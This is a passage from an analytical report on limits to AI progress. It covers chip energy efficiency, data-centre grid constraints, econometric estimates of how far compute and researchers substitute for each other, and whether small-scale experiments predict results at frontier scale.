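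These savings shrink once the rest of the server is included. Luo and colleagues found that the server's two AI chips used only 55 to 59 per cent of its energy, and that the other components drew nearly the same power at every setting. A developer who adds whole servers to make up for slower chips must power those components too. With AI chips at 57 per cent of the total, the largest saving in the stylised example falls from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent. The H100's 30 per cent saving in training falls to about 8 per cent. Servers with more AI chips for each ordinary processor would lose less of the saving, but measuring the chip alone overstates how much electricity extra chips can replace.

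### Better chips, shorter numbers and fuller use

More efficient chips offer a larger gain. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years, or about 40 per cent a year. Its earlier estimate for machine-learning chips was a doubling every three years, or 26 per cent a year. The newer figure covers only leading chips, so the difference does not show that progress has sped up.

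Demand for computation has grown much faster than chips' energy efficiency. The compute used to train models on text grows about fourfold a year, according to the estimate that Kim and colleagues used. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train the leading models was doubling annually. Each year, twice the power and 1.4 times the efficiency give 2.8 times the computation, so the remaining factor of about 1.4 must come from longer runs, fuller use of the chips or less precise arithmetic. With fixed power and training time, a developer relying on better chips alone would need about four years to get the increase that one year now brings.

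That developer would also have to replace working chips. An operator can change a chip's clock speed at any time, but the manufacturer fixes most of the chip's efficiency when designing it. This makes AI hardware a putty-clay technology.

Shorter numbers save energy because the circuits that multiply them are smaller and the chip moves fewer bits. Within the same 700-watt limit, an H100 can perform up to 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's 40 per cent trend holds the number format fixed at 16 bits, so gains from shorter formats come on top of it. But developers already train with 16-bit or shorter numbers, and 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching a single bit. Rounding errors may rule out some of those halvings. Lower precision can therefore raise efficiency several times over, but not indefinitely.

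Software affects how much of a chip's capacity does useful work. A server can process many users' requests together and fetch each parameter from memory once for all of them. In tests by Luo and colleagues, going from one request a second to 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 3.2, though the last doubling, from eight to 16, saved less than 2 per cent. An AI agent working alone on programming tasks used 63 times as much energy per token as the fully loaded server, because no other requests shared the chips, the agent reread a growing record of its own work, and the chips sat idle while it ran tests. Filling those gaps with other users' requests saves far more energy than adjusting the chips' clock speed.

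*Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* reports Google's estimate that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, after a 33-fold fall in a year. The estimate excludes training and does not compare answers of equal quality, so it does not measure progress in operations per joule. Energy per answer also depends on the length of a model's reasoning. In the Blackwell tests, turning on extended reasoning for competition mathematics problems increased the number of tokens by 75 per cent and energy use by 76 per cent.

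### Waiting for a grid connection

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In the agency's slightly lower projection from earlier in the year, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, consumption rises from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, and use by data centres built for AI triples. The shortage therefore arises because developers want very large amounts of electricity in particular places sooner than suppliers can deliver it, not because the world as a whole lacks electricity.

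Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counts 93 large AI projects with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running continuously, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, which is most of the increase in electricity use that the IEA expects from all data centres. East Money's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the same outlook, adds that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the market's current peak demand. Not all of those projects can connect to the grid soon.

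The largest sites have nevertheless grown quickly. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The IEA's projected tripling over five years is only about 25 per cent a year. Combined with a 40 per cent yearly gain in efficiency, it would allow AI computing to grow about 16-fold by 2030, whereas fourfold growth each year would multiply it a thousandfold. One company's training runs can grow faster than total AI computing by taking a larger share of it, but they could not keep growing fourfold a year for long.

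The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the multi-year bottlenecks. It also lists memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. A developer can work around a shortage of power by buying extra chips and running them slowly, but not if scarce memory or packaging makes those chips unavailable.

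Slow grid connections have led some developers in the United States to build gas-fired generators on site, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity at data centres worldwide by 2030, about a third to a half of what the 93 projects would need. Turbines are also scarce, because orders for data centres rose 70 per cent in 2025.

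Changing the rules for connecting to the grid may bring faster relief. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, storage and data centres, are waiting to connect. Better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect in the near term. A data centre that agrees to draw less power when demand peaks gives up a few hours of computation in return for an earlier start. Batteries would reduce that loss, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

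### Energy-saving invention after the oil shocks

The American economy has been through an energy shortage that it could not work around quickly. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) studied US fossil fuel use and found that σ between energy and a combination of capital and labour is very low in the short run. In a 2019 version of the paper, they called it near Leontief. But they found that over decades the other inputs can replace energy to a significant degree.

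Both findings can hold because firms have two ways to use less energy. With existing technology, they can use more machines or workers for each unit of energy, and the short-run σ measures how easily they can do this. They can also invent or adopt technology that needs less energy, which raises the efficiency factor attached to energy in the CES function. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an earlier paper by the same economists, estimates that energy efficiency responded strongly to the oil-price shocks of the 1970s and tended to improve faster when the efficiency of capital and labour improved more slowly. This suggests that saving energy took inventive effort away from other uses. In their global model, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), such invention keeps the resource's share of costs fairly stable in the long run, as a σ of about one would.

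Scarcity encourages this kind of invention when σ is below one, because the scarce input takes a growing share of costs, which makes technology that saves it more valuable. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) found that energy-saving progress was faster in countries where energy was scarce. The Netherlands, which had abundant natural gas, made no such progress.

AI hardware resembles the American economy in how it saves energy. Extra chips of a given design can replace only a modest share of the electricity, while new designs have enormously reduced the energy per operation over decades. But chips were becoming more efficient long before data centres had trouble connecting to the grid, so that trend is weak evidence that scarce electricity caused the improvement. A better test is whether efficiency is improving faster now than it did before. A site with a fixed grid connection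 can double its computation by installing chips that are twice as efficient, so its owner has a strong reason to pay for them, even though electricity costs little compared with chips.

If the electricity used by AI data centres grows 25 per cent a year, computing can grow fourfold a year only if operations per joule rise 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency would then have to double about every seven months instead of every two years.

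## Researchers and compute: estimates from AI companies' spending

The substitutions described so far mostly assume a fixed training method. Improving that method takes research labour and experimental compute. More researchers might make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, or they might soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

Economists have studied the trade-off between researchers and compute through indirect evidence, first from published research results and then from how companies divide their budgets. Nobody has measured it in hundreds of controlled runs, as has been done for model size and training text.

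### Published results in computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they recorded the compute it used and its accuracy on a standard test of either image classification or object detection. They measured a paper's contribution as its improvement over the models other researchers were then using for comparison. They measured this improvement in the odds of a correct answer, so a rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 67.

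Research labour was harder to measure, because papers contain no record of how much skilled work went into them. The team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal from the authors' records. The network had to reduce those records to a single number, which the team used as its measure of human capital. On papers outside the training set, it predicted more than 55 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

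Across both tests, doubling the compute went with 11 to 13 per cent faster progress, and doubling the human capital with 21 to 23 per cent. These figures assume a Cobb–Douglas function, in which σ is one. To check that assumption, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term to the equation for the logarithm of progress:

½ργβ (ln S − ln C)²

S is human capital, C is compute, and γ and β are their exponents. If σ is one, ρ is zero and the term vanishes. If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, and a project with a lopsided mix of talent and compute does worse than the Cobb–Douglas function predicts. In 10,000 random resamplings of the data, the estimates of σ clustered around one, roughly between 0.9 and 1.1, and were slightly above one where the data were most plentiful.

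That range is less precise than it looks. The added term approximates a CES function well only if σ is near one or the ratio of the inputs varies little. The compute figure also covers only the published model, not the failed attempts behind it. The study therefore shows how a team's skill and the size of its model combined in one paper. A company's researchers and thousands of trial runs may combine differently.

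### What a change in relative prices reveals

A company's budget is evidence about σ even if nobody can measure its research output. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how far a company shifts its spending towards compute in response depends on how well compute can replace researchers.

Let K now be research compute, L the number of researchers, r the price of a unit of compute and w the cost of employing a researcher. Suppose that research effort is a CES function of K and L. A company that minimises costs makes the inputs' relative marginal usefulness equal to their relative price:

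(a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)^(ρ − 1) = r/w

Solving for K/L, taking logarithms and replacing 1/(1 − ρ) with σ gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(a/(1 − a)) + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right is a constant, so plotting the log of compute per researcher against the log of the wage relative to the price of compute gives a line with slope σ.

### Four companies from 2014 to 2024

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu applied this method to AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods the paper lists add up to only 25.

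Much of the data is estimated. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include sales and operations staff. Financial statements give DeepMind's spending on staff up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental price of the chips each company was probably using by the number of operations those chips perform. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a year, and repeated the previous year's figure if the company released no major model. They had almost no data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year.

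They ran two versions of the regression. In the first, the input is total research compute. In the second, it is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs close in size to the company's largest training runs. The reasoning is that a larger model may need larger experiments, which the next section examines. If T is training compute, the number of such experiments is

E = xK/T

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. One experiment then costs rT/x, and the same derivation gives

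ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

The value of x does not affect the estimate of σ as long as x is constant over time. Both regressions allow for lasting differences between companies. The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
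| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Instrumental variable | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the main estimate, compute and researchers are strong substitutes in the first version and almost perfect complements in the second. The second version's σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

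The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because the usual method of calculating them is unreliable with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu ran simulations that added random errors to the data, based on how uncertain they were about it. This raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. Even then, the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the second is more than two below it, so the disagreement between the versions is not just noise.

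The checks on the first version differ from the main results more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the checks as qualitatively similar. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements or close to Cobb–Douglas. From 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49, less than one standard error above one. The second version never gives a σ near one, but its estimate of −0.77 from 2020 onwards suggests a problem with the data or the model.

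The instrumental-variable check deals with reverse causation. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, their pay and their use of compute may rise together, even if neither input is replacing the other. Whitfill and Wu used only the changes in relative wages that they could predict from local pay for skilled workers, assuming that local pay affects a company's mix of inputs only through its wage bill. The results barely changed. But local pay, relative wages and compute use may all have risen over the decade for separate reasons, and the regressions don't control for calendar year. A shared upward trend could make local pay look like a good predictor without removing the problem. In the second version, local pay is also a fairly weak predictor by the usual statistical test.

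### Why the two versions disagree

A hypothetical company shows how the same figures can give opposite answers. Each year its staff doubles, its training compute grows 4.5-fold, and compute becomes 30 per cent cheaper relative to wages. Its research compute stays at one third of its training compute, so it also grows 4.5-fold. The growth rates for staff and training compute are realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

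Compute per researcher then grows 2.25-fold a year while the relative wage grows 1.43-fold. In the first version, σ is ln 2.25/ln 1.43, or about 2.3. The company is shifting towards compute faster than compute's relative price is falling, as it would if compute and researchers were substitutes.

The price of a near-frontier experiment, however, is rising. Each year, such an experiment needs 4.5 times as much compute, while the price of compute falls to 70 per cent of its previous level, so the experiment costs 3.15 times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per researcher only halves, so σ is ln 2/ln 3.15, or about 0.6. The company reduces experiments per researcher by a smaller factor than their relative price rises, as it would if experiments and researchers were complements.

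In both versions, the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. This indicates that researchers and compute are substitutes if the input is compute, which is getting cheaper, but that researchers and experiments are complements if the input is experiments, which are getting more expensive. The choice between the versions depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and spending data alone don't show this.

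Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. When they first posted the work online, they leaned towards the second version for this reason, but conceded that the argument was far from conclusive. It is weaker still because research compute is imputed as a third of training compute, so any unexplained jump in one is also a jump in the other. Adding training compute would therefore distort the estimate even if the first version were correct.

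### The one-third assumption

If K is always T/3, then E is always x/3. The second version is meant to show how companies substitute between researchers and near-frontier experiments, but the number of experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Replacing K with T/3 on the left and moving ln T to the right leaves

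ln L = constant − σ ln(w/r) + (a coefficient) × ln T

The second regression therefore tests only whether a company with a given amount of training compute has fewer staff when wages are high relative to the price of compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that a company had 0.1 per cent more staff when the relative wage was 1 per cent higher. The regression explains 98 per cent of the variation in compute per researcher, but that figure is inflated because training compute is both an explanatory variable and part of compute per researcher.

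In theory, the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln T in the original equation must add up to one. The regression does not impose this, so it must separate the effects of two quantities that both rose throughout the decade. Errors in the estimates of training compute then distort the results disproportionately, because they make training compute seem less important to staffing than it is and the price coefficient shifts to compensate. At the invented company's growth rates, errors amounting to a quarter of the variation in training compute around its trend would turn a true σ of one into an estimate of about −0.05. Such errors are plausible when outsiders estimate most of the figures and some years' figures repeat those of the year before. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

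The next table changes the one-third assumption for the invented company by letting research compute grow at a different rate from training compute. Staff, training compute and prices grow as before. Both values of σ come from the theoretical relation, with the coefficients adding up to one.

| Yearly growth of research compute | Change in near-frontier experiments | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
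|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | up 33% | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| 4.5-fold, as assumed | none | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 2.86-fold | down 37% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5-fold | down 44% | 0.63 | 1.1 |

If research compute grows 2.86-fold a year, spending on it rises at the same rate as spending on staff, and σ is one in both versions. If it grows more slowly, the two versions' conclusions are reversed. That would require a large and sustained gap between the growth of research compute and that of training compute, because even at 2.86-fold growth the number of near-frontier experiments would fall almost a hundredfold in ten years. But much smaller gaps still change the estimates a good deal.

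### How much compute goes to experiments

The one-third figure comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories. The $1 billion was also an accounting charge, with the cost of compute spread over several years. Assuming a two-year schedule, Epoch AI put the actual research spending at $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion on research and training. The reported figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year.

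Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The largest run, for GPT-4.5, would have cost about $400 million if it used about 70,000 H100 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, figures near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for trial runs, generating synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, so much of what the company counted as training was probably experimental.

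Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. The last column of the table shows how much each company spent on all other research and training compute for each dollar it spent on final runs.

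| Company | Period | Total research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.4 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.1 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.4 |

Whitfill and Wu's assumption corresponds to 33 cents in the last column. They took the ratio between two of OpenAI's budget categories and applied it to the compute of released models, which is only a small part of the training category. For OpenAI in 2024, this understates experimental compute about 28-fold if each dollar buys the same number of operations. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

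An error of this size does not bias the estimate of σ if it is constant. Whitfill gave a short proof of this in reply to a reader who pointed out that the imputed figures were far too low. If true research compute is q times the imputed figure K, ln q is added to the constant term and the slope is unchanged. The regressions allow for lasting differences between companies, so q can also vary from one company to another. The estimate is biased only if q changes over time along with relative prices.

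The available figures don't show whether q has changed over time at any of the four companies, but there is reason to expect it to change. A company that trails the leaders can copy methods that others have already tested, so it may need fewer experiments for each final run. Denain and Wu suggest this may explain MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs, although Z.ai does not fit the pattern and three companies are too few to test it. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's q would have changed as it moved to the front of the field.

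Events after 2024 show that the ratio can change quickly. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's compute budget grew from roughly $7 billion in 2024 to about $17 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is inferred from the company's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times the 2025 budget. The budget also pays for serving customers, so it does not measure research compute directly. Even so, research compute very probably grew relative to the largest training run, while an estimate based on the one-third rule would have shown research compute falling.

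### Whether companies minimise costs

The method also assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and researchers at the prices in the data. Readers of the online version doubted this. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's research staff would speed up its research 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would speed it up only 1.18-fold. With those returns and a Cobb–Douglas function, a cost-minimising company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader estimated the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly one-ninth of that.

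Whitfill answered that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those figures give a ratio of salaries to compute of 0.7 and a discrepancy of about 3.5 times. If experimental compute instead cost $4.5 billion, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the ratio is about 0.16 and the discrepancy is about 16 times. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends heavily on what counts as research compute. Because the returns are only guesses, the exercise does not prove that companies fail to minimise costs.

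One possible explanation is that employing researchers costs more than their pay, because a company that doubles its staff in a year also has to recruit people, train them and find managers for them. These adjustment costs would not bias the estimate if they stayed in proportion to wages. If they rose faster than wages as OpenAI and Anthropic expanded after 2021, the true relative wage rose faster than the measured one, and the first version overstates σ. Pay in company shares has a similar effect, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary was always 40 per cent of total pay, while the value of shares in these companies has risen enormously.

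Companies may also have paid less than the listed price for compute, since large buyers get discounts and some companies received computing capacity through partnerships with investors such as Amazon. They may also have bought chips to serve future customers or to prepare for automated research, in which case their spending is a poor measure of current research. Whitfill accepted that adjustment costs and discounts could bias the results if they changed over time, and suggested controlling for the previous year's staff to partly correct for this.

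The headcounts cause two further problems. First, if sales and operations staff grew faster than research staff after ChatGPT's release, the data overstate the growth in researchers. Correcting this would raise σ in the first version and tend to lower it in the second, moving both further from one. Second, Whitfill and Wu in some cases calculated average pay by dividing total spending on staff by headcount. If the headcount for a year is too high, compute per researcher and the relative wage are both too low by the same proportion, which creates a spurious correlation between them and pulls the estimates of σ towards one.

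Readers also pointed out that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The first version leaves this out, so it understates how quickly useful compute became cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and helps experiments as much as other uses, σ for the invented company falls from 2.3 to about 1.3. The correction moves the estimate closer to one but cannot take it below one. It makes no difference in the second version, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest training run in the same proportion.

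Whitfill agreed with another objection, that σ may have changed as the industry grew. The estimate of 1.49 from 2020 onwards is lower than the 2.58 for the whole period, as one would expect if compute was becoming a poorer replacement for researchers. With a standard error of 0.67, however, the difference could easily be due to chance. A change in σ would matter for forecasts of an AI-driven acceleration, because the acceleration would push the ratio of research labour to compute far outside the range seen so far. The estimates also treat all researchers as identical, so they apply to hiring more researchers and not to having researchers who think faster or better.

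### Research since the 2025 estimates

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) with seven others. It describes their earlier findings as inconclusive and lists no newer estimate of σ between researchers and experimental compute. It proposes surveys and experiments inside AI companies, which would avoid relying on market prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still cites the 2025 paper for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labour, but leaves that possibility out of its own model.

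The spending data so far give little reason to think that researchers and compute are strong substitutes rather than strong complements. They do show that an estimate of σ means little unless it specifies whether the input is total compute or near-frontier experiments. The computer vision estimate of about one falls between strong substitutes and strong complements, but it comes from a different kind of research and does not settle the question.

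Extending the same regression to more recent years would not be simple. Whitfill and Wu assumed that people did all the research work before 2025, and considered this assumption borderline for 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies now use some of their compute to do researchers' work, so headcount no longer measures research labour. A new estimate would have to separate this compute from the compute used for experiments, and the September 2026 paper found no public data on how much companies spend on compute for researchers' work.

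## Small experiments in place of large ones

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they counted all research compute or only trial runs close in size to the largest models. Which conclusion is right depends on how large a trial must be for researchers to rely on its result. Suppose the compute needed for a reliable trial is proportional to T^s, where T is the compute of the largest training run. If s is zero, a trial that was large enough ten years ago is still large enough, and only total research compute matters. If s is one, the compute for each trial must grow in proportion to T, and so must the research compute needed to run the same number of trials.

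Researchers can economise on compute by getting reliable results from smaller trials, or by choosing trials so well that they need fewer of them.

### Testing changes on a ladder of models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer uses small trials. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. Before training it, the team tested every proposed change to the method or data on a "ladder" of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion such parameters. The team first fitted a curve to the unchanged method, loss = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and b is negative. If the changed method reached a loss of L with compute C, its compute efficiency was

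(1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

The measure is the compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new method used. The team treated differences below 5 per cent as noise and accepted a change only if it helped reliably across the ladder.

Small runs can mislead if their task is easier than the final run's. Beam's final run repeated some of its text many times, whereas a short run on the same dataset would have used mostly fresh text. The team therefore shrank the dataset in proportion to each run, so that text was repeated as often as in Beam's final run.

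Beam's final loss matched the prediction, on a curve covering four orders of magnitude in compute. If all the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grew with the square of model size. In that case, the 6-billion-parameter model took about a fifteenth of Beam's compute, and a 500-million-parameter model about a two-thousandth. The team found little useful signal in models below 500 million parameters. It saved compute on the larger trials by bundling many promising changes into one run. The successful prediction supports the method as a whole, but a change the team rejected in smaller trials might still have helped at full size.

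### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier study had estimated at 22,000-fold. They began with small Transformers, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the main earlier design for language models, gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

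They then trained models of different sizes, with at most 29 million parameters. A Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a moderate loss, but 29 times to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains.

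| Innovation | Reduction in compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute instead of Kaplan's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from training larger Transformers rather than from discovering new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an innovation of this kind can look modest or even harmful in a small trial, so a limit on compute could prevent researchers from finding it.

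The Transformer is weak evidence for that warning. Its lead and its steeper improvement were visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a researcher who compared several small sizes could have noticed them. The division of compute between model size and text is a better example. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule and Chinchilla's perform almost equally well and diverge only in larger runs. But later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to how his team counted parameters and set the learning rate, which more careful work on small models might have corrected.

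Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress argues that existing models of a software intelligence explosion assume researchers produced gains that may have come from larger training runs. If the stock of chips stops growing, those gains stop too, and an explosion becomes less likely. The review also estimates software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. Some earlier analyses assumed threefold, and the higher estimate makes an explosion more likely. On balance, the review's author considers an explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out.

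The review acknowledges that the evidence for scale dependence is shaky. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend over about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gain grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of 1.8 over that range. The two largest innovations still account for most of the logarithmic gain if the difference in slope is 25 per cent larger or smaller. However, the experiments did not vary the training data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data may explain most software progress. Models had also kept improving over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

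### When small trials pick the wrong winner

Some improvements shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after tuning each one carefully. The best group, which includes Muon, trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small but not large scale.

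Small trials seem better at rejecting bad ideas than at ranking good ones. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested nine changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters and again in models with 3 billion. Seven changes helped at both sizes, and the other two did harm at both. But the order of the seven changed so much that their ranking at the smaller size did not predict their ranking at the larger one. Some of this reordering was probably noise, because there was only one run per change and the differences between changes were small.

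*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found similar reversals in the ranking of eight methods for training a model after it has learned to predict text. Changing the loss function shifted scores by only about one percentage point, while changing the model's size shifted them by about 50, so the order of many loss variants mattered little. A developer can therefore use small trials to discard most ideas and run large trials only on the most promising ones.

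Small experiments cannot replace large ones for methods that need a capable model to begin with. Epoch AI suggests that training on human ratings of answers, or training a model to reason at length, would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of either idea then, but could not have seen its value.

### How small a reliable trial can be

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning explains much of the distrust of small models, which are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, about 8 per cent of the combinations of settings that the team tried came close to the best loss, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. With only four combinations at each size, the team could see no scaling law. With 64, a rough law appeared, and with 256 an accurate one. The search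 takes little compute at the smallest size, 4 million parameters, where one run uses a 65,536th of the compute of a billion-parameter run and all 256 together use less than half a per cent.

The team then returned to a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a Transformer should normalise its internal values before or after each layer's main calculation. The experiments used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model, and they favoured normalising before, now the usual practice. The forecast for larger models depended on whether both designs approach the same loss floor. Normalising before stays ahead if they do, but normalising after eventually overtakes it if each design has its own floor. Small runs provide little evidence about the floor, so Lourie and colleagues advise against choosing a design by long extrapolation alone.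 They also limit their advice to changes in the model, because a lower loss may not mean greater capability if the training data has changed.

*Meta Models* (2026) tested long extrapolation on Delphi, a set of training runs by the Marin open-source project. It used 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations to predict the loss of larger ones, including one with 333 times as much compute. Its machine-learning method missed the largest run's loss by 0.032. For comparison, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026. The two figures come from different test texts, but they suggest that a forecast can be accurate enough for planning a run and still too rough for choosing between two methods. Some of the error may cancel when researchers compare two methods directly.

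### What past innovations cost to discover

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the compute later used to train Chinchilla. Nine innovations needed almost no computation, often because they only made an existing calculation faster, although some still needed many chips for a short test. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or with only eight H100s.

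Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute they needed grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, s is about 0.6, or between 0.4 and 0.8 across the interval. This estimate is rough. Researchers may have used more compute because they had more, which would make s too high. The figures also leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and companies' unpublished innovations, any of which could change the trend.

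For the invented company in the previous section, σ was 2.3 for total research compute and 0.6 for near-frontier experiments. At an intermediate s, with the compute for each trial growing 2.53-fold a year, σ is about 0.2, which is lower than both. Each year a trial becomes 1.8 times as expensive relative to wages, yet the company runs only 11 per cent fewer trials per researcher. Making trials smaller can let a company run more of them with the same compute, even if researchers remain a poor substitute for trials.

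### The falling number of near-frontier experiments

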